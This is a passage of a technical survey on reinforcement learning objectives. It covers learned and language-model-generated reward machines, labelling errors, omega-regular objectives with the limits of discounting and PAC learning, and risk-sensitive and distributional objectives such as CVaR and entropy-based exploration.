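With this extra power, the machine may have infinitely many states, so a table of values may never be complete and Q-learning loses its guarantee of convergence. An agent can feed the counters into a neural network as numbers, but Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the guarantee. The counterfactual method would also need to change, since the agent can't make an update for each of infinitely many states.

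On the version of the task with N = 1, they also compared agents that could see the machine's state with agents that couldn't. The agents that could see it learned to succeed reliably within 1,000 episodes, and the others did not. The better language is therefore of little use unless the agent can see the machine's state.

### Learning the machine from rewards

If the environment already gives the right rewards but nobody has written down their structure, the agent can try to infer the machine. The usual method starts with a one-state machine and revises it whenever an observed reward contradicts it. Suppose the robot has to infer why it sometimes loses a point at the switch. The first visit gives −1, which fits a one-state machine that gives −1 for every visit. The second visit gives +1. A one-state machine can't give both rewards for the same event, so the program looks for a two-state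 machine. The third visit gives −1 again, so the second visit must have returned the machine to its first state.

This method fails when rewards vary randomly, because two runs with the same events can receive different rewards. Either no machine fits both runs, or the program keeps adding states to fit the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, lets each transition give a random reward. Only the average rewards affect which policy is best, so the program looks for the smallest machine whose averages all lie within a known margin of the observed rewards. When a new run contradicts the current machine, the program first tries to adjust the averages and adds states only if that fails.

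The method assumes that noise doesn't hide real differences between rewards. For example, it can't distinguish a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1, because the first range lies inside the second. In a simulated mining task with fluctuating ore prices, it found the best policy faster than a simpler method that replayed each contradictory run 20 times and averaged the results. A third method, designed for exact rewards, ran out of time. Without noise, all three did equally well.

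Krug and Neider remove a different requirement, the labelling function. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a condition on the raw observation, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". Their method can also learn the numbers in these conditions if the designer supplies a template such as "x lies between two values". Agents learned optimal policies in an office grid where they had to visit three places in order. In a continuous version of the office, they learned good but not optimal policies, partly because neural networks replaced the tables of values. The learned boundaries of the first target area were off by at most about 0.002, in an office 15 units wide. A neural network given the last 100 observations did worse than the agents with reward machines, although those observations should have contained all the history needed.

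Some events, such as a car keeping a safe distance for the last two seconds, are hard to recognise from a single observation. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, describe such events with signal temporal logic, which applies to measurements that change over time. A formula has a margin as well as a truth value, so it can record how safe the distance was. But if an event depends on the last two seconds, its label again depends on past observations. They therefore recommend keeping the time windows short and showing the agent both the current margins and the machine's state.

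In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the labels and the machine together, even from images. They replace the machine's fixed transitions with probabilities, so that neural network training can adjust the labels and transitions together to predict the rewards. Agents that used the resulting machines generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent neural networks, the standard way of giving a network memory. The experiments used the true number of event types, which a user would rarely know.

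All these methods infer the structure of rewards that already exist. They help an agent remember the right things, but a designer who has no correct reward yet can't use them to get one.

### Generating the machine from a description

A designer without a reward function can describe the task in words and have a language model write the machine. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in three simulated settings: a grid, a robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a room of objects seen from the agent's viewpoint. One instruction was to visit six objects, always red before blue and blue before green. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote ten machines for each task, and 114 of the 120 gave the same rewards as an expert's machine on every sequence of events. The other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 were correct. None of the tasks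 involved counting modulo a number, so the results don't show whether the model could write a correct machine for rewarding an even number of visits.

The same model also labelled the images by answering questions such as "Is the drawer open?". The researchers trained the agents with the experts' machines rather than the generated ones, so the success rates below measure the labelling and the learning but not the quality of the generated machines.

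| Setting | Success rate over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Grid | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Robot arm | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Room | 0.56 to 0.93 |

Agents did worse on all 12 tasks when the model judged progress or success on the whole task from images, without a machine. On the task with six objects in the grid, their success rate was close to zero, compared with 0.98 with a machine. A single image may not show which objects the agent has already visited, but the machine records this.

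### Wrong labels

The guarantee for Q-learning on the product assumes that the labels are correct. If they are wrong, the effect depends on how the designer computes the reward. Suppose a simulator gives the true reward while the agent tracks the machine state with a faulty sensor. The same pair of environment state and machine state can then receive different rewards depending on what the sensor missed earlier, so the reward is no longer Markov and the guarantee fails.

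If the rewards are also computed from the faulty labels, learning can still converge, but to the best policy for the wrong objective. For example, a camera might miss every visit the robot makes from the left. The robot could then pass the switch once from the left, leave it in the wrong position and still collect the full reward. Li and colleagues accept this risk when they train a classifier on labelled runs and compute rewards from its output.

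Parity is especially sensitive to labelling errors. An agent that must visit a red object can simply go back if the sensor misses the first visit, but a single missed or imaginary visit to the switch makes the count wrong until another error happens to cancel it. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the machine has the right parity after n steps with probability

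$$\frac{1+(1-2p)^n}{2}$$

If 2% of labels are wrong, this is about 72% after 20 steps and 56% after 50, which is little better than chance.

Parac and Ardon reduce the damage by giving the agent a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. They estimate how often each label is wrong and use rules such as "a locked drawer can't open" to discount implausible events. With 2% of labels flipped at random in the grid, agents given probabilities succeeded 79% of the time on the six-object task and 85% on a task with forbidden objects, compared with 55% and 70% for agents that treated every label as correct. The robot-arm task with the worst labels was to close and lock the drawer and window, where the model correctly identified whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images. Agents that treated these labels as correct succeeded 16% of the time, agents given probabilities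 53%, and agents given perfect labels 97%.

Probabilities would help much less with the switch. After 50 steps with a 2% chance of error at each, the robot would give its best guess a probability of only 56%, and it could not use a rule about plausible events to decide whether to pass the switch once more. It would need a way to check the switch directly.

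## Objectives over runs without an end

A reward machine can give a reward for success at the end of a run, but some tasks have no last step. A delivery robot may work for years, and nobody can say on any particular day that it has met the requirement "never hit anyone". The machine can still store everything relevant, but the designer has to turn an endless series of rewards into one number, usually by discounting them or taking their long-run average. Either method can rank policies wrongly even when the machine stores the right information.

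### Three kinds of endless objective

"Reach the goal eventually" is a reachability objective. A finite part of a run can show that the agent has succeeded, but not that it has failed, since it may still reach the goal later. "Never fail" is a safety objective, for which a finite part of a run can show failure but not success. "Return to the charger again and again" requires infinitely many visits, so no finite part of a run can show success or failure.

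All three are omega-regular objectives, the sets of endless runs that a Büchi automaton can recognise. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton with some marked states, and it accepts a run that passes through marked states infinitely often. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) notes that omega-regular objectives include everything linear temporal logic can express, and more. A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the objective.

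When the objective is to keep returning to a target forever, how often the agent returns doesn't matter. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always returns every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of returning at every step and a 0.5 probability of never returning. The first policy is better because it always satisfies the objective. But if each return earns a reward of 1, the expected long-run average reward per step is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

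### A sure path and a gamble

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal eventually and can choose between two actions. The first always reaches the goal in 20 steps. The second reaches it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. The first action is the right choice because it reaches the goal with probability 1 rather than 0.9.

If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and discounts by γ per step, the sure path is worth γ^20 and the gamble is worth 0.9γ. The last column of the table gives the length at which a sure path becomes worth less than the gamble.

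| Discount factor | Sure path, 20 steps | Gamble | Sure path loses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 12 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 107 steps |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1,055 steps |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore gambles. A discount factor above about 0.9945 makes it take the sure path, but any fixed discount factor below 1 fails again if the sure path is long enough. A designer who knew the length of the longest path could set the discount factor high enough. In reinforcement learning, however, the designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, and so doesn't know how long the sure path will take.

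### No discounted reward works for all probabilities

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues consider a designer who knows the states, the actions and which states are goals, but must choose a reward and a discount factor before learning the transition probabilities. They prove that for some environments, every such choice fails under some transition probabilities, meaning that the policy with the highest return doesn't have the best chance of reaching a goal. This holds for every discounted reward machine, and even for bounded rewards that depend on the whole history.

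In the proof, the agent chooses once between going directly to the goal and entering a waiting room. Suppose first that the agent can never leave the room. The reward must then favour the direct action by some margin, and because of discounting, almost all of that margin must come from the first t steps, for some t. Now suppose that the room has a door to the goal that opens with a tiny probability at each step, and that the direct action has a small chance of leading to a dead end. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is better. But if the door will probably stay shut for the first t steps, the returns hardly change, and the agent still takes the direct action.

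For example, if the door opens with probability 0.001 per step, the agent receives 1 on arrival, and γ is 0.99, then waiting is worth about 0.09, even though the door eventually opens with probability 1. A direct action that works 99% of the time is worth about 0.98.

A designer who knew the probabilities could work out the best policy and reward its actions directly. The theorem rules out a reward that works without that knowledge. Alur and colleagues note that the same proof, with small changes, also works for safety objectives.

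### No guarantee from a fixed amount of data

An algorithm might do better by working with the objective itself instead of a reward. The usual standard is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy scores within ε of the best. The number of samples needed must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold for every environment of that size.

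Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a temporal-logic objective is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed N, the first N steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the objective. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the goal eventually" and "never fail" don't. Objectives that fail the condition remain unlearnable even if the algorithm can try any action in any state at any time.

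Their proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. The agent starts in a state with two actions, and either action usually leaves it where it is. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action reaches the goal eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action ends up in the trap. But until the agent has seen itself leave the starting state, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both, it needs at least

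$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the result by showing that every objective without a fixed deadline has some endless run whose verdict can still be reversed, no matter how long the run has gone on. They build the same pair of environments around that run. When they tested existing algorithms, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

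Discounted rewards have PAC guarantees because they give little weight to rare events that take a long time to happen. With p at one in a million and γ = 0.99, the right action is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0, so a wrong guess barely lowers the discounted return, even though it turns certain success into certain failure under the real objective.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety objectives have no PAC guarantee. They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness, meaning that a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the best choice. For example, suppose a robot can stay on a ledge or jump. If the ledge never crumbles and the jump is always fatal, it should stay. But if the ledge has a one-in-a-million chance of crumbling at each step, and the jump has a one-in-a-million chance of landing somewhere permanently safe, the robot should jump, because staying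 forever is certain to end in a fall. No finite set of measurements can rule out such small differences.

### Discounts close enough to 1

The negative results do not rule out a reward with an adjustable parameter ζ that works once ζ is close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues construct one for any omega-regular objective. They run the environment together with a Büchi automaton and add a finish state. Each time the automaton makes an accepting move, the run jumps to the finish with probability 1 − ζ. For the objective "return again and again", each return is an accepting move. The agent maximises its chance of finishing. A run that would otherwise return forever is certain to finish, while a run with only a few returns probably won't finish if ζ is close to 1.

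Hahn and colleagues prove that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, the best policy for finishing is also the best for the objective. It is enough that

$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max}<\Delta$$

where f_max is the largest expected number of accepting moves before a run settles into its permanent pattern, and Δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

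Suppose one policy returns 20 times and then stops, while another returns forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never returns. At ζ = 0.9, the first policy finishes with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88, so it wrongly ranks above the second, which finishes with probability 0.8. At ζ = 0.99, the first policy finishes with probability about 0.18 and ranks below the second. But if it returned 200 times before stopping, it would finish with probability about 0.87 and rank above the second again.

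If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives the right answer in theory, but a low ζ can still mislead a learner in practice. In one test, the agent chose between two chains. The first, which was the wrong choice, had accepting moves all along it but none afterwards. The second had none until it reached an endless accepting loop. After 20,000 episodes at low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the two equally. Its estimate for the first chain fell to the correct value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

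At that setting, a run needs an average of 10,000 accepting moves to reach the finish. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that such late rewards require long training episodes. They propose giving rewards earlier, which is equivalent to a biased form of discounting. Alur and colleagues describe this as discounting only at the steps where the agent receives a reward.

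*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. In a marked state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts by γ_B. In every other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, with γ approaching faster, each policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the objective. So when both factors are close enough to 1, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the objective.

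The threshold matters because a policy that returns every n steps has the value

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}$$

when it starts from a marked state. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these factors, returning every 10 steps is worth 0.99, but returning every 1,000 steps is worth only 0.50, although both satisfy the objective with certainty. The factors were adequate for their test, in which a simulated robot learned to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, avoid a danger zone and alert an adult if the baby woke. The automaton had 47 states, and together with the grid it made 940.

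For a fixed setting, Q-learning converges to the best policy for these rewards. Whether that policy is also best for the objective depends on a threshold the designer can't compute without the transition probabilities.

### Long-run averages

A long-run average is not affected by delay. If the agent receives 1 at every step after reaching the goal, the sure path of 20 steps has an average of 1 and the gamble has an average of 0.9. Lengthening the path does not change either average. Alur and colleagues prove that this reward works for reachability in every environment. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first failure and 0 afterwards.

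A reward received only once does not change the long-run average, so the reward function needs memory to reflect a single event. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. With a memoryless reward, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same average. A reward machine can distinguish them by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

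Rewarding an agent for returning again and again is harder. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only labels, such as "at the charger", works for this objective in every environment. The machine must give a higher average reward to a policy that keeps returning than to one that does not. But visits can be so rare that the two averages are almost equal, and the agent then prefers a policy that is slightly less than certain to keep returning.

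Le and colleagues avoid this by building a separate machine for each environment and having it read states and actions too. The machine records the transitions seen so far and uses them to find closed loops that would satisfy the objective forever. It assigns one action to each state in such a loop and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent takes those actions. An agent that returns every ten steps therefore receives as much reward as one that returns at every step. If the agent were rewarded just for being in the right area, a robot that should go back and forth between a charger and a nursery could stay at the charger. When the agent departs from the assigned actions, the reward stops until the agent discovers a new transition.

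This machine preserves the optimum for every omega-regular objective, whatever the transition probabilities. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best success probability. However, the machine can be very large because it needs a memory state for each possible set of observed transitions. With 100 possible transitions, there are about 10^30 such sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

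After the translation, the agent must maximise a long-run average, and averages have no PAC guarantee either. Le and colleagues therefore solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted chance of failure is 1/k². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onward every policy is optimal. In the 20-step example, the discount factor passes the threshold of 0.9945 in round 181. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell which round that is.

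### Learning without rewards or discounts

Two papers from 2026 work directly with the probability of reaching a goal. This approach covers every omega-regular objective, because an agent can maximise its chance of success by maximising its chance of reaching a state from which it can succeed with certainty. The set of such states depends only on which transitions are possible.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that PAC guarantees become possible when the smallest transition probability is known. Its algorithm uses a guess for this probability and halves it at every stage, along with the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10, when it reaches 1/1,024. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the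 next best, every successful stage gives an optimal policy. With probability 1, every stage after some finite point gives an optimal policy. Palasamudram and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 method by Majumdar and colleagues, whose regret guarantee still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly, but it can't signal when it has reached that point.

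Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, use ordinary Q-learning with the discount factor set to 1. This can fail if the environment has a region where the agent can stay forever. Waiting there carries no penalty, so "wait" and "go" can have the same value, and an agent that always picks "wait" never reaches the goal. The estimates can also get stuck if they all start at 1, because the value of waiting in a state is updated from that state's own estimate. Chang and Bansal prove that if no such region exists, the method converges to the optimum with probability 1. In the mathematics, the expected time until the run ends takes the role that a discount factor normally has. Collapsing each region into a single state makes any environment meet this condition, but someone has to find the regions first. With 1,000 states and four actions, the method stores 4,000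 values, while a full table of transitions would have 4 million entries.

Finite-data guarantees are still possible when they depend on features of the environment. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample counts for returning repeatedly under a constraint, if the algorithm can sample any state and action. It leaves open the extension to all omega-regular objectives.

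### What the designer can give up

A designer who needs a guarantee from finite data can set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 20 steps" favours the sure path, while "within 10 steps" favours the gamble, so the deadline has to reflect a real preference. The agent's state must also include the time left, so a deadline of 1,000 steps can multiply the number of states by 1,000. Nothing after the deadline counts, so a robot that must stay safe for 1,000 steps is not penalised for crashing at step 1,001.

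If delay matters, the designer can discount the objective itself. The gamble at γ = 0.99 is then correct, because the designer has decided that saving 11 steps is worth a 10% risk of never arriving. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds discounting into the temporal operators. The best policy may then need infinite memory, but using the same discount factor for every operator avoids this.

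When neither change is acceptable, as with a safety requirement that has no natural deadline, the designer has to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. For reachability, however, a reliable lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough for a finite-data guarantee. Without such a bound, Yang and colleagues point to algorithms that return a policy together with a bound on its distance from the best, though in the worst case that distance bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

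## Objectives about the distribution of runs

A policy's chance of success is an average over its runs, with each success counting as 1 and each failure as 0, and so is its expected score on the route problem. Some objectives are not averages over runs. A designer may want a robot to divide its nights evenly between rooms, or a delivery service whose times hardly vary from day to day. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the agent has achieved either goal, and no reward can rank policies correctly by these goals, even if it depends on the whole history.

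### The mixture test

Let G(h) be the total reward for a run h, with or without memory, and let P_π(h) be the probability of that run under policy π. The expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,G(h)$$

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before the run, then follows π₁ after heads and π₂ after tails. The probability of each run is now the average of its probabilities under the two policies, so

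$$J(\text{mixture})=\tfrac12 J(\pi_1)+\tfrac12 J(\pi_2)$$

The mixture's return lies between the returns of the two policies, or equals both. If a designer ranks the mixture above both policies, or below both, no reward can express that ranking. This is why no reward could express the taxi company's preferences.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot works in room A or room B each night, and the designer wants an even split in the long run. Entropy, a common measure of evenness, is 0 bits if the robot always works in the same room and 1 bit if it splits its nights equally, for instance by tossing a coin each night. If a night in A earns a reward of a and a night in B earns b, the coin toss earns (a + b)/2 on average, which can't be more than both a and b. Setting a = b makes the coin toss one of the best policies, but the robot can then earn just as much by always working in A.

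A low-variance objective fails in the opposite direction. A delivery policy that always takes 20 minutes has a variance of 0, and so does one that always takes 40. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a variance of 100, so a designer who wants low variance ranks the mixture below both policies.

A reward can express the expected value of a nonlinear function of a single run's total, because that value is an average over runs. For example, it can express the expected square root of the total once the agent remembers the total so far. For the same reason, a reward can express a Sharpe ratio computed within one run, but it can't express the variance across runs.

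### Coverage within one run or across many

Whether a reward can express even coverage depends on where the designer measures coverage. Suppose the robot now works two hours a night and can change rooms after the first hour.

| Policy | Average entropy within a night | Entropy over many nights |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, then stay in that room all night | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin every hour | 0.5 | 1 |
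| Spend one hour in each room | 1 | 1 |

If the robot should visit both rooms every night, the designer can give a reward of 1 when it spends its second hour in the room it hasn't yet visited. If only the long-run split matters, all three policies are equally good, but no reward can rank the policy of tossing a coin and staying in the chosen room above both "always A" and "always B".

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) describes work by Mutti and colleagues, beginning in 2022, showing that a policy with the best long-run distribution can do arbitrarily badly when the agent has only a limited number of steps. The policy of tossing a coin and then staying is a simple example. It would suit a robot that collects temperature readings over a year, but a cleaning robot that followed it would leave one room dirty every night.

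A designer who cares about a fixed number of nights, such as 30, can treat them as one long run. The entropy over those nights is then a property of a single run, so a history-dependent reward can express it. The robot must remember from night to night how often it has visited each room.

### Risk preferences that need no memory

An agent with a nonlinear utility usually has to remember its total so far, but there are exceptions. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identify them for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They ask which measures of the return distribution a backward calculation can maximise exactly in every environment. They allow the calculation to carry the whole distribution of future returns, and they prove that any such measure must have two properties:

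- **Independence.** This is the classical axiom about mixtures, applied to return distributions.
- **Translation.** Adding the same constant to every return doesn't reverse the order of two distributions. The constant stands for the reward that the agent has already collected.

Among measures that change continuously with the distribution, only the mean and the exponential utilities work, along with measures that rank distributions in the same way. The exponential utility of a return G is

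$$U_\lambda(G)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda G}\right]$$

The agent avoids risk when λ is negative and seeks it when λ is positive. As λ approaches 0, the utility approaches the mean. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², the utility equals μ + λσ²/2, so a negative λ penalizes variance. Rosas and colleagues find that, among averages taken through a utility function, only this family meets their aggregation condition.

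The table illustrates the difference using a choice between a certain reward of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 8. Each cell gives the value of the certain reward, then the value of the gamble.

| Utility of the total | Nothing earned so far | 10 already earned |
|---|---|---|
| Expected square root | 1.73 against 1.41 | 3.61 against 3.70 |
| Exponential, λ = −0.5 | 3 against 1.35 | 13 against 11.35 |

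With the square root, the agent should take the certain reward at first and the gamble once it has earned 10, so it needs to remember its total. With the exponential utility, both values rise by exactly 10 and the choice stays the same. If the rewards themselves are certain, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda\max_{a'}Q(s',a')}$$

Discounting breaks this exception because it shrinks future gambles, and an agent with a fixed λ is less risk-averse when gambles are small. At λ = −0.5, the agent prefers the certain 3 if it chooses now. If the choice comes 22 steps later and γ is 0.9, discounting shrinks both options to about a tenth, so the agent prefers the gamble. An agent can still work backward with a different λ at each step, but its policy then depends on the time as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential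 Utility* (2026) reports finding no earlier table-based learning algorithm that reaches the best time-independent policy for this discounted problem.

A backward calculation can evaluate some measures that it can't optimise, such as the variance of a fixed policy's return. Marthe and colleagues also bound the error from storing a return distribution as N equally weighted points. For averages over the worst runs, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a test with 1,000 points and chains of up to 70 steps, the errors also grew quadratically but were several times smaller than the bound. A designer can therefore use the calculation to compare given policies, but using it to choose the action that looks best at each step can miss the best policy.

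### Adding a stock of past rewards

Ávila Pires and colleagues, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the two ideas. Their agent carries the distribution of future returns and also remembers a running total, which they call the stock:

$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which the agent discounts from the current step. The designer chooses the starting stock c₀. For example, to have an agent collect exactly three apples, the designer can start the stock at −3, add 1 per apple, and score the final stock c as −|c|. The same trained agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2.

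They prove that a backward calculation can maximise a measure of the final stock's distribution under these conditions:

- **Indifference to mixtures.** If one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it still does when chance picks the starting point.
- **Indifference to γ.** Multiplying all returns by γ doesn't reverse the order of two distributions.
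- **Lipschitz continuity**, for endless discounted runs only. A small change in the distribution changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The conditions on mixtures and γ are also necessary. If either fails, there is an environment in which picking the best-looking action at each step gives a suboptimal policy. Whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary remains open, but Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example of failure without it. Suppose the score is the probability of a positive return, and the agent can finish, with reward 1, or wait, with reward 0. Waiting one step and then finishing still gives a positive return, so waiting always looks as good as finishing, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never finishes.

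Every expected utility, meaning the average of some function f of the final stock, is indifferent to mixtures. For runs of limited length without discounting, the method therefore works for any f. With discounting, f must also satisfy f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for some α. The equivalent reward is then

$$\alpha f(c_{t+1})-f(c_t)+(1-\alpha)f(0)$$

with α as the new discount factor. Without discounting, α is 1 and the reward is the change in f, as in the method of Nägele and colleagues. No reward of this kind exists for a measure that isn't an expected utility or isn't indifferent to γ.

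The backward calculation can nevertheless optimise some measures that have no equivalent reward. One such measure gives a policy 1 if its total is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin between a safe policy and an unsafe one scores 0, the same as the unsafe policy, whereas any reward that separated the two policies would place the coin toss strictly between them. The measure is still indifferent to mixtures, because that condition forbids only reversals and allows ties. A designer who only needs a best policy can use an ordinary reward that subtracts a point whenever a run ends with a negative total. The lack of an equivalent reward matters if the designer also needs the measure's ranking of the other policies.

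### Averages over the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a widely used risk measure, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. It fails the mixture test. Suppose τ is 0.5, one policy always returns 0, and another returns 3 in three quarters of runs and −3 in the rest. The worst half of runs averages 0 under either policy, but −0.75 when a coin toss picks the policy for each run.

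No single reward can therefore rank policies by CVaR, but a family of rewards can find the best one. The measure can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G)=\max_q\left\{q-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,q-G)\right]\right\}$$

For a fixed threshold q, the expression in braces is an expected utility, so a reward can express it once the agent remembers its total. The designer finds the best policy for each q and keeps the policy and threshold that give the highest value. In the example, the maximum is at q = 0 for the policy that always returns 0 and at q = 3 for the other. With a stock, one agent can learn to solve all these problems at once, since changing q changes only the stock's starting value.

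The designer can find the lowest variance in the same way, because the variance of G is the minimum of E[(G − m)²] over all targets m. For each m, the designer finds the policy that minimizes this expectation, and then chooses the policy with the smallest value across all m.

In their first test of the stock with a neural network, Ávila Pires and colleagues asked agents for particular returns on a grid of 16 cells, with one cell worth 2 and another worth −1. They trained 30 agents, and each had to produce all the requested returns.

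| Requested return | Average return |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| −2 | −1.85 |
| −8 | −7.87 |

Discounting makes some exact returns impossible to achieve. When asked for a return it had already produced, each agent came within about 0.03 of it every time.

In a test of CVaR, a safe cell gave a reward of 1, and a cell with a reward of 3 lay behind cells that gave −2 half the time. The same trained agent went to the safe cell when τ was small and took the risk more often as τ rose. Some runs earned nothing, a bad result at any τ, because errors in choosing the starting stock made all actions look equally good and the agent moved at random.

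For tasks such as searching for a new algorithm, where bad attempts do little harm, a designer might average over the best runs instead. In one test, the highest return required three lucky rewards in a row. Once an agent aiming only for the top few per cent had missed one, it could no longer reach that return. Its remaining actions all tied, so it again moved at random. A designer who uses this measure should check what the agent does after its first failure.

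### Changing the reward as the agent learns

When the designer wants even coverage, the best policy may be a mixture that does better than any of the policies in it. Maximising one fixed reward never requires mixing, because at least one deterministic policy is always among the best. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to prove that for some objectives, no fixed Markov reward has exactly the same set of best policies.

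*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan et al., 2018) solves such problems with a sequence of rewards. The method works for any smooth concave function of the share of time spent in each state. Concave means that a mixture of distributions scores at least the average of their separate scores. The agent keeps a collection of policies, each with a weight. In every round, it estimates the share of time the collection spends in each state. The reward for a state is the gradient, the rate at which the score would rise if the agent spent more time there. The agent trains a new policy on this reward, adds it to the collection with weight η, and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays 1.

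For entropy, the reward for a state with share d is log₂(1/d), apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the cleaning robot initially spends 90% of its time in room A, and η is 0.2.

| Round | Time in A and B | Entropy in bits | Reward in A | Reward in B | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.32 | Always B |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.84 | Always B |
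| 3 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.24 | Always B |
| 4 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.996 | 1.12 | 0.89 | Always A |

In round 1, A's new share is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. After round 4 it rises again to about 0.57, so with a fixed η the shares keep swinging around one half. A smaller η narrows the swings but requires more rounds.

The designer has to deploy the whole collection, because the last policy never leaves one room and the final reward doesn't favour any policy, since the two rewards are equal at an even split. The robot draws one policy at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Every run may then stay in a single room, although the average over runs is even. Hazan and colleagues note that a single randomised policy can produce the same shares by choosing each action in a state as often as the collection does there on average. This policy can change rooms during a run, but it doesn't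 guarantee that every run covers both.

For smooth objectives, the bound on the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth when probabilities are near zero, so it needs a slight modification, which makes the bound depend on the number of states. With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives about 25 million rounds, each with its own training problem. The experiments needed far fewer. On two small control tasks and a simulated four-legged robot, entropy rose steadily and the agents soon reached most of the accessible states. The only comparison was with an agent that moved at random, so the experiments show that the method works but not that it beats other ways of exploring.

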